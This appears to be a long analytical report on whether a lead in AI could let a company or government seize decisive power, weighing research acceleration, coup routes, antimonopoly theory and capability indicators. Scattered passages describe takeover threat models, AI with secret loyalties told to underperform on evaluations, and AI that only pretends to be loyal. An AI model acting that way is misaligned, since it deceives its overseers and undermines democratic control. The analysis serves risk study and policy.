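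A skeptic could object that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns in politics. The outcome of a coup depends on whether a particular general answers the phone or a crowd stays home, and a planner ten times better than the best human might predict such things only slightly better. Forethought would have to reply that quantity makes up for this, since a billion competent advisers could study every official and every legal loophole at once, even if none of them was a genius. That reply is reasonable for hacking and propaganda, where more labor produces more results, but less convincing when the outcome depends on a few people's nerve during one night.

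### How a lead in time becomes a gap in ability

The leading developers are currently close together. In November 2026, the newest OpenAI model matched Anthropic's on one broad index of capabilities and was three points behind on another, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that one developer could still pull far ahead, because the same lead in time becomes a much larger lead in ability if AI greatly speeds up AI research.

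Cotra gives no figures, but the arithmetic is simple. Suppose that the follower repeats the leader's path exactly, a fixed number of months later. The gap between them is then everything the leader achieved during those months:

gap in ability = lead in time × average pace of progress during that time

Ability is measured here in months of progress at today's pace. A three-month lead is worth three months of progress if the pace stays the same, and 24 months if AI has made research eight times faster. If the pace instead rises to twice today's in the first month, four times in the second and eight times in the third, the lead is worth 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 months.

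METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. If that length doubles every four months, a three-month lead means that the leader's model can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the follower's. If progress were eight times as fast, the length would double every two weeks, and the same lead would amount to six doublings, or tasks 64 times as long. If the follower's model could do a day's work, the leader's could do about three months' work.

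The follower will eventually speed up too. In the table, which continues the example, the leader works at eight times today's pace for three months, then returns to the old pace because the easy improvements have run out. The follower does the same three months later.

| Month | Leader's level | Follower's level | Gap (months of progress at today's pace) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
| 1 | 8 | −2 | 10 |
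| 2 | 16 | −1 | 17 |
| 3 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| 4 | 25 | 8 | 17 |
| 5 | 26 | 16 | 10 |
| 6 | 27 | 24 | 3 |

In this example the lead peaks in the third month and is back to its starting size by the sixth. One of the good outcomes Hadshar lists is that an intelligence explosion (a feedback loop in which AI improves AI) fizzles and laggards catch up. The leader would then have to turn its advantage into something more durable within a few months. Forethought thinks it could do so by buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on its competitors or sabotaging their projects. If research keeps accelerating, the gap keeps growing and the leader has no such deadline.

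### How much AI speeds up AI research now

An eightfold acceleration is hypothetical. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, revised its estimate of how quickly METR's task length was doubling in 2026, from every five and a half months to every four. The new pace is nearly 40 percent faster, but this doesn't show that research accelerated by 40 percent, because the group revised its estimate partly in response to changes in METR's test and the release of new models.

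A stronger claim appeared in November, when one segment of Christiano's interview, according to Zvi's account, was titled "METR says AI progress doubled, so why is revenue growth slowing?" If the pace has doubled, the three-month lead in the example is now worth six months of progress at the old pace. That is far less than 24 months, but it would be a large change for one year. AI doing research would not account for all of it, because developers have also been spending much more on chips. The title's question is also fair, because one might expect revenue to reflect it if models were improving twice as fast in ways that customers cared about.

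Most people who predict a much greater acceleration expect it later. Christiano says that capabilities will probably improve much faster within a year or two, as AI automates AI research the way it has already automated some of mathematics. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said in November that forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves. Meta is building such models, so Wang has an interest in people believing they will be powerful, although he was asking the industry for more caution.

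The main objection to these predictions is that research also requires experiments, which take chips and time. Suppose half the time on a typical project goes to thinking and coding, and the other half to waiting for experiments. AI that did the thinking and coding instantly would make the project only twice as fast. To make it eight times as fast, AI would also have to eliminate three quarters of the waiting. Good ideas also become harder to find, so each doubling of effort may yield less than the last.

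People who expect rapid acceleration reply that better researchers waste fewer experiments. An AI that could predict which ideas would fail could skip them, or test them on small models that take minutes to train. Nobody knows how much this would speed up research. This is probably the most important empirical disagreement in the argument, because a three-month lead is quite alarming if AI can multiply the pace of research by eight, but hardly alarming if it can only double it.

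### Whether the leader's know-how would spread

The calculation also assumes that the follower takes as long as the leader did to make the same advances. In practice, followers have usually moved faster and spent less, because they know that a method works and often know roughly how. If know-how spread well enough to put the follower only one month behind, the peak gap in the example would fall from 24 months of progress to eight. DeepSeek imitated models like GPT-4 at low cost, which shows that know-how can spread on a large scale.

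It happened while the leaders were selling access to their best models. A developer that keeps its best model for its own use gives imitators much less to work with, since they cannot query it or build applications on it. Its engineers might still take ideas to other companies, but a company that has replaced most of its researchers with AI will have fewer people who could do so.

Theft could also spread capabilities. Christiano doubts that the leading developers' security is good enough to stop a very powerful model, or the techniques behind it, from leaking or being stolen. He warns that a developer that paused for safety reasons might find that another country had taken its model. But a stolen model would also shrink the gap between developers, which weakens the argument about a decisive lead, though few people would be reassured if the gap closed because a foreign government had copied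 the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

### Who would have access

Even a very large lead might do little harm if everyone could use the leading model. This is roughly the case now, except that employees of AI developers can use models with few safety restrictions some months before the public gets a more restricted version. Hadshar suggests that if competition stays strong, consumers will have smarter and smarter models, which could make people's abilities more equal.

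Forethought expects access to the most capable AI to narrow for two reasons. First, companies will not sell the public the most dangerous abilities, such as advanced hacking and weapons design, and they may restrict their own employees too. These restrictions are sensible, but a chief executive could ask for an exemption to save time, or a head of state could demand one on national security grounds, and few employees would be able to refuse. Second, researchers have access to the best models because their work requires it. If AI did the research, a company would have no practical reason to give that access to anyone but its leaders.

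The delay before release also matters more when progress is fast. If progress were eight times as fast as today, a company that used each model internally for three months before selling it would always be ahead of its own customers by 24 months of progress at today's pace. The same calculation applies to a lead over a rival, but the company can set the length of this lead itself.

Outsiders might not know that the gap existed. When Forethought wrote, companies did not have to disclose publicly what their internal models could do. A model with a secret loyalty could also be told to perform badly on tests. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reports that President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 setting up evaluations of frontier models and early access to them for the government. Participation is voluntary, so a company that wanted to hide a model could decline.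 Early access also gives a small number of officials use of the model, and officials are on Forethought's list of possible conspirators.

### Factories, armies and the power of the state

The fourth premise, that the lead would outrun the state's defenses, attracts the most skepticism, with good reason, because weapons have to be manufactured as well as designed. Even if AI compressed years of weapons research into a month, factories, mines and power stations would hardly change in that time. If the leader's advantage lasted half a year, as in the table, it might be over before the first production line opened.

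Forethought describes routes that avoid some of this difficulty:

| Route | What it requires besides a lead | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly building weapons | Automated factories and robots under the group's control | Time, materials, discovery |
| Hacking military systems | An army that already relies on autonomous weapons | Varied and well-defended systems |
| Misleading officers through an AI adviser | An army in which most officers consult the same AI | Several independent advisers |
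| Winning power through strategy, propaganda and legal maneuvers | A politician or party to carry it out | Elections, courts, the press |

Hacking military systems requires no factories, but it works only if the army has already bought autonomous weapons. A group that builds its own weapons does need factories, though perhaps not many. Forethought observes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. The political route requires neither weapons nor factories. It takes longer, happens largely in public, and suits someone already in government.

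A lead in AI is probably not decisive by itself, but it becomes decisive when combined with something else, such as control of industry, an army that has automated too quickly, or public office. This makes the danger harder to judge by comparing rival models' scores.

The state would also defend itself. It can arrest executives, cut off the electricity to a data center or take over a company. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a government tries the much milder step of breaking up a company as a monopoly. By then the company has automated its own research, replaced its employees and built an enormous industrial base of factories and robots. The chief executive orders his robots to make an army of tiny drones, kills or disables the leading officials and declares himself head of state. The scenario is fairly far-fetched, but it shows why timing matters, because the government had the legal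 power to act all along and used it only when the company could already resist.

Cotra adds a reason why a government might wait too long. The police need cars to catch criminals in cars, and they will increasingly need AI to catch criminals who use AI. If one company's AI were far better than any other, the police and the army would have to buy it, and the state would then depend on the company for protection against the company itself. The company could also decline to sell its best AI and instead use it to develop weapons. One remedy she proposes is to make companies sell any model they use internally. Christiano, whose concern is AI escaping control, doubts that current methods of governance would reveal in time that something had gone badly wrong.

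The objection is still strong. Companies have buildings, bank accounts and staff subject to the government's laws, and officials are already paying close attention to the leading AI developers. Transformer reported in June that senior members of the Trump administration had discussed taking equity stakes in major AI companies. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's article, thought the government was much more likely to partly or fully nationalize the developers than to be overpowered by one. Linch also noted that nationalization has its own problems of power concentration, because the executive branch could then decide what the most capable AI was trained to do. A government strong enough to stop a company is dangerous for the same reason if its leader wants to stay in office forever.

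### Whether anyone would do it

Most chief executives and presidents do not want to be dictators, and those who do may be afraid of failing. The United States did not use its atomic monopoly to conquer other countries. This might suggest that the final premise is the weakest.

Forethought argues that many people who would never plan a coup might take an easy opportunity to seize power. It expects that preventing such opportunities would prevent most attempts, even if a determined plotter could still get around the safeguards. Its story of a government project to build superintelligence illustrates how someone might slide into a coup without ever thinking of himself as the villain. The project's director fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, and on his AI adviser's suggestion he makes all future systems secretly loyal to himself. When the president later escalates a conflict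 with a foreign power, the director takes over to stop him.

A coup is also easier when fewer people have to agree to it. One honest officer can expose a plot that needs a thousand participants, but a plot that needs only three may include nobody who objects. The AI itself might refuse to help, and developers could train it to obey the law no matter who gives the orders. However, the executives most able to abuse a model are also the most able to get a version without such restrictions.

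### Estimates of the risk

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a LessWrong post that first appeared in Forethought's newsletter on November 26, gives the most detailed recent estimates. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. This assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that developers solve the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people in charge of them intend. The figure combines nonplus's intuitions with a simple model whose inputs are also intuitions, and nonplus describes the ranges as wide.

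The 23 percent applies only if both conditions hold, so it contributes less than 23 percentage points to the overall probability. If the chance of both holding were 50 percent, for example, it would contribute about 11.5 points. A coup could also happen if developers fail to solve alignment. Forethought thinks that a group might seize power with AI that was only pretending to be loyal, and hold power until the AI took over.

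Routes involving a head of government account for more than half of the 23 percent. The two most likely routes overall are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and a democratic leader joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes led only by the head of a company add up to about 8 percent. The main reason given for the low figure is that the company's government would notice the company's growing power and could step in.

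The 8 percent understates how much the companies matter, since a president who joined forces with an AI company would also be relying on that company's lead. Still, it suggests that a policy aimed only at ambitious chief executives would miss most of the danger. The estimate also depends heavily on the government's ability to intervene, which fast progress might remove, according to the strongest version of Cotra's argument. Someone who agreed with her about speed would probably raise the 8 percent.

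In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that five or more of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. Those who expected more authoritarian states argued that rapid progress in AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression. The forecast concerns authoritarianism of the familiar kind, which still needs many officials and soldiers, any of whom might refuse an order.

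## When market power becomes political power

The tools of competition law alone give a lawyer no reason to ask whether a company has power over the government. Antimonopoly writers have asked that question for more than a century, and many would reject a sharp distinction between power over a market and power over a state.

### A tradition concerned with more than prices

Louis Brandeis, later a Supreme Court justice, made the classic case in *Other People's Money* (1914) that a financial oligarchy endangers political liberty as well as trade. A congressional inquiry had just described how a few financiers, known as the money trust, controlled whole sectors of the American economy.

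The legal scholar Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, uses this history to defend structural separation in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019). She finds six recurring reasons for past separations: removing conflicts of interest, stopping companies from using protected profits to enter new markets, keeping vital services stable, promoting diversity, limiting the concentration of power, and making rules easy to enforce. Congress kept banks out of other businesses partly because it feared letting the same few people decide who got loans and who got copper or grain. When the courts broke up the telephone monopoly AT&T in 1982, Judge Harold Greene also barred the company from electronic publishing for seven years. AT&T could have slowed competing publishers' news on its own lines, which Greene considered a danger to free speech.

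Khan also borrows from republican political philosophy, which holds that one person dominates another if he can interfere in her life as he pleases, even if he never does. If Amazon could ruin a merchant by removing her from its marketplace, it dominates her however well it treats her. By the same reasoning, a chief executive who could overthrow the government would dominate it even if he chose not to. So the antimonopoly tradition does have a reason to object to a decisive lead in AI.

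The tradition's remedy is less clearly right. Khan argues that separation addresses the source of power rather than its use. But a separated cloud company could still cut off a developer, so someone who objects to it having that ability would also want a duty to serve every customer, or more suppliers.

### How the argument applies to AI

The antimonopoly argument about AI and political power has four premises. Companies with market power earn unusually high profits and make others, including governments, depend on them. Both give the companies influence over the rules and the officials who make them. Separation would reduce the profits and the dependence. With less influence, the companies would have less unaccountable control over public life.

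Ganesh Sitaraman warned a Senate forum on AI that economic power often becomes political power, and that the federal government could come to depend on a few companies and individuals for critical resources (*Statement of Ganesh Sitaraman*, 2023). He suggested treating cloud computing as a utility and separating it from the layers above it.

*The AI Octopus* (Project Syndicate, 2024), by the law professor Eric Posner, compares the large technology companies to the money trust. The top seven then made up 30 percent of the value of the S&P 500, whereas banks had reached only 16 to 19 percent in the 1920s. Posner also expected the investments, board seats, joint projects and friendships that connect the companies' executives to make collusion easier. His figures show that the companies are very large but not how often they get their way in Washington, and a high share price partly reflects profits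 that investors only hope for.

According to ProMarket, a publication he helps edit, the economist Luigi Zingales argues in *Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (2017) that companies in very competitive markets have little motive or money to distort the rules. Each is too small to gain much from a favorable law, and competition leaves no spare profits for lobbying. Companies in concentrated markets have both the motive and the money. Zingales calls the way economic and political power then reinforce each other a "Medici vicious circle", after the Florentine banking family.

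But a competitive AI market might consist of large companies. Goldstein and Salib imagine four companies in 2045, each earning a profit of only about 1 percent of its revenue, or $100 billion a year. Each would also be big enough to gain enormously from a single law, so price competition would not be enough to keep them out of politics.

### What happens to lobbying after a merger

The most direct test of Brandeis's idea comes from Cowgill, Prat and Valletti (2024), in *Political Power and Market Power*. They combined data on American mergers from 1999 to 2017 with data on lobbying and campaign contributions. They used an event study to see whether companies' lobbying changed after a merger, and a differential exposure design to see whether changes were larger where exposure to mergers was greater.

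With both methods, Cowgill and colleagues found large and lasting increases in lobbying after mergers, by individual companies and by trade associations. Some companies set up their first in-house lobbying team or their first political action committee, which collects and distributes campaign money. The evidence that campaign contributions rose was weaker.

Their explanation is a model in which a few companies lobby over regulation and also compete for customers. A simplified, invented example shows why a merger might matter. Suppose a favorable rule would be worth $100 million in total to an industry of five equal companies, and the lobbying campaign would cost $30 million. Each company would gain $20 million, so none would pay for the campaign alone, and each would hope the others did. If two of them merged, the new company would gain $40 million and would pay for the whole campaign itself.

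Two weaknesses limit what the study can prove. Companies choose when to merge, and a company that expects trouble with regulators might merge and hire lobbyists for the same reason. The study also measures what companies spend on influence, not what they get for it. Equitable Growth's *New research suggests connections between market concentration*, a comment on an earlier version, called the findings intriguing but preliminary and not yet robust enough for antitrust enforcers to use.

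### Whether separation would reduce influence

Even if mergers increase lobbying, separation might not reduce it. If Amazon had to sell its cloud business, a favorable rule about cloud computing would be worth just as much to the buyer as it had been to Amazon. The merger in the example above mattered because it combined two companies in the same market, and separating the stack would not undo that kind of merger. A company that already has a lobbying office would probably keep it, and the separated business might open its own.

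Separation could still divide political influence, even if it didn't reduce the total. An integrated company has one position on whether clouds must treat all AI developers equally. A separate cloud company and a separate developer would probably lobby on opposite sides, and legislators who hear from both sides are harder to capture. Khan mentions that small independent banks lobbied effectively for the law that kept bank holding companies out of other businesses.

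Television offers some evidence on whether separation reduces influence over what people see. Independent producers' share of the three big networks' prime-time programs fell from 33 percent in 1957 to 4 percent in 1968. The government then restricted the networks' control over production. Between 1970 and 1990, the number of independent stations rose from 65 to 340, and the networks' share of the prime-time audience fell from 90 to nearly 62 percent. Khan concludes that the rules worked. But cable and video recorders spread in the same years, so it is hard to say how much of the change separation caused.

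AI agents could become the next gateway of this kind. In *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* (November 2026), Von Thun, who directs the European branch of the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly group, argues that people will find it much harder to leave an agent than a chatbot, because the agent knows their preferences and works through their email and bank accounts. He fears that companies and governments could use what agents learn to spy on people, manipulate them or blackmail them. He accepts that the market is still competitive, but expects that to change because Google combines its agent with search and Android, Meta with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Microsoft with Office.

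A rule that separated only cloud computing from AI models would not stop Meta from putting its agent into WhatsApp. Jayapal's framework would, by keeping AI companies out of social media. Von Thun recommends conduct rules that would bar companies from favoring their own agents, make it easy to switch between services, ban invasive surveillance, and require agents to act in their users' interests.

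Separation would do even less about the government's own dependence, because it adds no suppliers of computing power. Sitaraman would address that dependence more directly by having the government run its own cloud and hire many more AI specialists, so that it relied less on contractors and the biggest technology companies.

The last premise, that weaker companies would mean less unaccountable control, is also open to doubt. The American Institute for Economic Research (AIER), a free-market think tank, complains that Zingales overlooks the opposite danger, a government that controls companies in all but name. Under Jayapal's charter, companies would need Congress's approval to operate, which would give them a strong reason to please whoever held the majority and an even stronger reason to lobby. The charter might still be worth having, but it would move some of the companies' power to politicians.

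In a VoxEU column, Cowgill and colleagues make a more modest claim for antitrust, treating it as a complement to lobbying and campaign finance rules, which act on influence directly. They also suggest that merger guidelines might take lobbying power into account. Such guidelines would reach further than a separation rule because they would apply to mergers between companies in the same layer.

### Influence over a government and the power to override it

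A lobbyist succeeds only if legislators vote for the bill, officials carry it out and courts uphold it, and any of them might refuse. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape policy and public opinion, and they delayed regulation for a long time. Governments eventually taxed and restricted them anyway, because the companies could influence the state but had no means of defying it.

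A company that has only influence loses when a government firmly decides against it, as the banks did in the 1930s and AT&T did in the 1980s. A company with decisive strategic capability could defy such a decision, for example by ignoring a court order to sell a business.

Antimonopoly writers could reply that influence might keep a government from making such a decision. Officials who rely on a company's advice, money and computers might sincerely come to believe that what suits the company is good for the country, and the company would then have no need to override the government.

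### How a small elite could rule without a coup

Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described such a future to the career advice organization 80,000 Hours. In her scenario, elections continue, but small groups in the parties choose the candidates, increasingly with biased AI systems run by the big technology companies. Hardly anyone has a job, so the candidates compete over who will hand out the most money, and voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs decide foreign policy, direct investment and shape what people believe.

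Hadshar thinks AI would make it much easier to turn wealth into power. A billionaire today has to find people with the right skills who are willing to do what he wants, and organizations become unwieldy as they grow. With capable AI, he could buy more chips and run more copies of it. Most people could also no longer exert pressure by going on strike.

Her interviewer objected that pensioners and the unemployed already vote and that democracies look after them reasonably well. Hadshar agreed that values matter and that some redistribution is likely, but did not want to rely on the goodwill of people who no longer needed anything from the public. She compared the situation to the resource curse, the tendency of governments that live on oil or diamonds to neglect their citizens. Norway is a democracy and gets roughly 30 percent of its government revenue from oil, while the Gulf states get about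 70 percent and Equatorial Guinea about 90 percent. Norway may have stayed democratic because its institutions were already strong, or because it never depended on oil as heavily. There are too few such countries to tell which explanation is right, and a state that lived almost entirely on AI would depend on it more than Norway depends on oil.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general version of this argument. Governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because the state needs them as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. AI could remove that need without anyone planning it. Companies would replace workers to save money, and governments would replace soldiers and officials to keep up with rival states. Companies that grew rich would use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and the resulting policies would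 make them richer.

Remedies could backfire too. If the government taxed AI profits and paid everyone an income, citizens would have money, but they would lose their leverage over the state and the state would gain leverage over them. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become permanent, and they admit nobody has a plausible plan to prevent it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress continues without interruption. This is a large assumption because people losing their jobs would still have votes and might use them to slow automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on automation to be hard to maintain, because a country that gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind those that did not. It is hard to know which pressure would be stronger.

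### What the gradual route owes to profits and what it owes to AI

The table separates the parts of the gradual route that depend on market power from those that depend on what AI can do.

| Part of the route | Does it need market power? | Does it need much more capable AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Companies pay for lobbying and persuasion | It helps, though size alone may be enough | No |
| Officials and voters rely on a few companies' AI | Yes | Only somewhat, since people already use AI for advice |
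| Workers lose their bargaining power | No | Yes |
| The state lives on taxes from AI | No | Yes |
| Police and soldiers can no longer refuse orders | No | Yes |

Separation could help most with officials' and voters' reliance on a few companies. If different companies supplied the agent that chooses people's news, the tools parties use to pick candidates and the software that advises ministers, no single owner could bias all of them. But that would require several companies in the same layer, and the benefit would shrink if all their products ran on the same model.

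The parts that depend on capability seem more dangerous. Hadshar says that if AI never improved beyond its present level, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power, of a kind seen before in history. Without better AI, monopoly profits would give companies the influence that Brandeis feared, but the country would still need its workers and soldiers.

Competition might even speed up the loss of workers' leverage. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a company that insists on human supervision loses business to one that lets AI decide, so stronger competition makes it harder for any company to keep people in charge. Their proposals include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, taxes on AI revenue to subsidize human work, and faster and more representative democratic processes. None of these restricts who may own which layer of the stack. Separating the layers would still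 leave the economy dependent on AI, just as an oil state that split its national oil company into drilling, pipeline and refining businesses would still depend on oil.

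## Four cases that tell the two harms apart

A company that lobbies, or that officials depend on, has some power of both kinds, so the two harms are easy to confuse. Two tests help to separate them. The price test is whether a harm would remain if every price and contract term were competitive, and the sales test is whether it would remain if the company sold nothing.

Overcharging disappears under both tests, because nobody pays too much at competitive prices and a company without customers has nobody to overcharge. A coup by people with exclusive access to the best AI remains possible under both, because the plotters use the AI themselves. The results for other harms are mixed.

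| Harm | Does it remain at competitive prices? | Does it remain if the company sells nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Overcharging and foreclosure | No | No |
| Lobbying by a very large company | Yes | No, once its money runs out |
| A coup with secretly loyal AI | Yes | No, because the army or the government has to buy the AI first |
| A coup with exclusive access to the best AI | Yes | Yes |

If ASML stopped selling its machines tomorrow, its customers would be worse off than at almost any price it could charge, so the sales test has to describe a company that never had customers rather than one that has just cut them off. A company that never had customers would need investors or a government to pay for its chips.

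### A monopolist with no lead in AI

ASML, the only maker of EUV lithography machines, is the clearest case of market power without a capability lead. Its customers have no other supplier, and any overcharge raises the cost of advanced chips. That harm would end if ASML charged a competitive price. ASML does not train leading models, although in 2025 it bought about a tenth of Mistral, a French AI developer. A government could buy any AI that ASML's executives have.

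ASML could still affect who leads in AI by choosing its customers. At present the Dutch government makes the most important of those choices, and it has for years refused to let the company ship EUV machines to China.

### A lead that nobody can buy

The opposite case is a developer that trains the world's best model and uses it only internally, so the model has no price and no market share. No company is known to be in that position, but Anthropic is partly in it with Mythos, its line of models for cybersecurity and biology research.

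According to the software company FullStack, Anthropic gave the first version to about 50 partners, including Apple, Google and Nvidia, in April 2026 and extended it to roughly 150 organizations in June. A week later, in collaboration with the American government, it launched Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic described it as the same underlying model as its public Claude Fable 5, with some safeguards lifted.

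Researchers soon found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the government imposed export controls. Anthropic then suspended access to both models for all customers until the controls ended in late June, according to news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*. For up to three weeks, no customer could use the models, but Anthropic's own staff may well have kept using them.

But it did not have much of a lead. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into its Capabilities Index. Fable 5 scored 161.0 on it, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which had been on sale since April, scored 161.3.

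The restrictions are looser now. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, announces that Fable is available to everyone and Mythos to organizations that apply and pass a check. When Fable's filters block a request, such as one to write code that exploits a security hole, an older and weaker model answers instead. Both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so comparing prices would not reveal that some customers get abilities that the public does not.

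Other systems have no customers. Epoch AI's list of models marks AI Co-Mathematician, a Google DeepMind system from May 2026, as unreleased and gives it no index score. The index requires results on enough public benchmarks, and outsiders can't run them on a system they can't access.

The best evidence about unreleased models comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they learned of three models that had finished training between July and October and were still unavailable to the public when the report came out on November 5. One of them may have been released as Fable 5.2 four days later.

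Anthropic had published an estimate that its models were improving 1.7 times as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR included the unreleased models and got 1.9, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. By a crude calculation, the difference over one year is about two and a half months of progress at the old pace. That gap is small, and the interval is wide enough that it could be noise. Employees using the most capable internal model thought it made them 12 times as productive, about double their estimate for Mythos 5. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence.

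The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a jump at Mythos. Outsiders will find it hard to check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster.

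### Both harms, and neither

A company would have both kinds of power if its model were far better than any other and its customers had no alternative. The nearest example is OpenAI with GPT-4, which topped Epoch AI's index for 352 days from March 2023. Anyone who wanted the best model had to buy OpenAI's, directly or through Microsoft.

That lead did not threaten any government, because GPT-4 could not plan a military campaign or break into well-defended computers. The length of a lead is therefore a poor measure of the threat unless we also know how capable the AI is. If a company had a 352-day lead with AI that surpassed the best human experts, it might be able to overcharge its customers and overpower the state, and a price cut would help only the customers.

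GLM-5.2 gives its Chinese developer, Z.ai, neither market power nor decisive strategic capability. Z.ai released the model in June 2026 for anyone to download and use without restriction. Z.ai can't charge much for running it, since any cloud company can run the same weights. GLM-5.2 scored 152.7 on Epoch AI's index, well behind the leaders. The model could still help a criminal, but that is a different danger from concentrated power.

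According to Epoch AI, the best downloadable models lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, between January and May 2026. The four-month estimate is lenient because an open model only has to beat an older closed model in at least 5 percent of resampled scores to count as caught up. Requiring a strictly higher score makes the lag six months. The top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points is about seven months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, so half a year is probably a better estimate than four months.

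### When a government has the lead

If the most capable AI belonged to a defense ministry, it would have no price or market share, and a competition authority would have nothing to investigate. The strategic danger would remain under both tests. It may also be the more likely danger, since routes involving a head of government made up more than half of nonplus's estimate of the risk of extreme power concentration.

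No government is known to own a model ahead of the commercial ones, but the events of June show that officials can decide who uses a model without owning it. The American controls concerned exports, yet they led Anthropic to cut off every customer. A government that could keep using a model itself while making the developer withhold it from everyone else would have exclusive access without having trained the model.

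A government could also gain a longer lead than any company has. According to Epoch AI, every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. If the American government took over the leading developers, it would gain their lead over China.

Outsiders might have to infer such a project from missing information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov suspected that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because they had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission.

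### What the indicators measure

Competition authorities look at sales and prices, while people worried about a decisive lead look at model scores and dates. The most quoted figure on such leads comes from Epoch AI, which counted 17 leading models from February 2024 to June 2026. The median model led for about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, for 98 days.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* says that the lead "changed hands" 17 times, which overstates the turnover, because a company's new model often replaced its own old one. Counted by company, some leads have lasted more than half a year. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 led in succession for 194 days. From April 2025, OpenAI replaced its own leading model three times before Google's Gemini 3 Pro took first place in November, about seven months later.

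Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score, however small, as a change of lead. If it required statistically significant differences, several leads would be somewhat longer.

Token prices can mislead because customers pay for finished work, and one model may use far more tokens than another to finish it. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra's list price as $8 and $40 per million tokens, the same as Fable 5.2's. Yet *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (InfoCity, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at a twentieth of the cost.

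| Indicator | Harm | Latest figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market share | Market power | About 75% of American chatbot use for ChatGPT (December 2025) | Depends on how the market is defined |
| HHI | Market power | About 1,150 or 5,800 for models, depending on the data | Same |
| Price above cost | Market power | Costs are private; the two newest top models have the same list price | Cost per task can differ greatly |
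| Index score | Capability lead | Fable 5.2 at 65 and Google's best at 60 on one index (news.at, November 2026) | Leaves out unreleased models |
| Length of lead | Capability lead | Median of seven weeks per model (Epoch AI) | Longer when counted by company |
| Turnover at the top | Capability lead | 17 leading models in 28 months (Epoch AI) | Counts tiny gains |
| Gap between internal and released models | Capability lead | Pace of 1.9 with unreleased models, 1.7 without, at one developer (Infobae) | Needs access that companies can refuse |

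### Why a competitive market could still produce a decisive lead

In one hypothetical case, four developers each have a quarter of the market and sell equally good models at close to cost. The HHI is 2,500 and the Lerner index is near zero. One developer then trains a much better model, keeps it for its own research and goes on selling the old one. Market shares and prices stay the same. A regulator reviewing the market a year later would find the same four companies competing just as hard.

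Something a little like this happened in September 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, had GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first on its index, with 53 points each. Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable $7.63, so customers could get the same quality for less than half the price, and the market looked healthy. By then Anthropic had finished training at least one of the three unreleased models that METR examined. OpenAI presumably had unreleased models too, and nobody outside the two companies could have said which was ahead.

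Competitive prices don't rule out a decisive lead, because such a lead doesn't have to come from sales. It depends on how a developer's best AI compares with the state's defenses, and the models on sale may not be the developer's best. Any gap between its best model and the ones it sells would also matter more if AI progress sped up.

### Why short leads are still evidence

Nobody seems to have a decisive lead now, and much of the evidence for this is that leads have been short. In April 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 on Epoch AI's index, five points more than Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released a week before. A five-point gain usually takes about four months, but Anthropic nearly closed the gap 47 days later with Fable 5.

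Similarly, in November Fable 5.2 came out eight points ahead of GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index, and eight days later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which closed most of the gap.

If one company had discovered something the others could not reproduce, its rivals would be unlikely to catch up so often and so fast. A secret lead is possible, but it would have to be large and recent and not show in the company's products. METR's findings are evidence against such a lead at Anthropic, because human researchers were still in charge there and used AI mostly as an assistant. Rivals can also buy some of the tools they need to catch up. According to InfoCity, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, the first time it has given that rating to a model the public can use.

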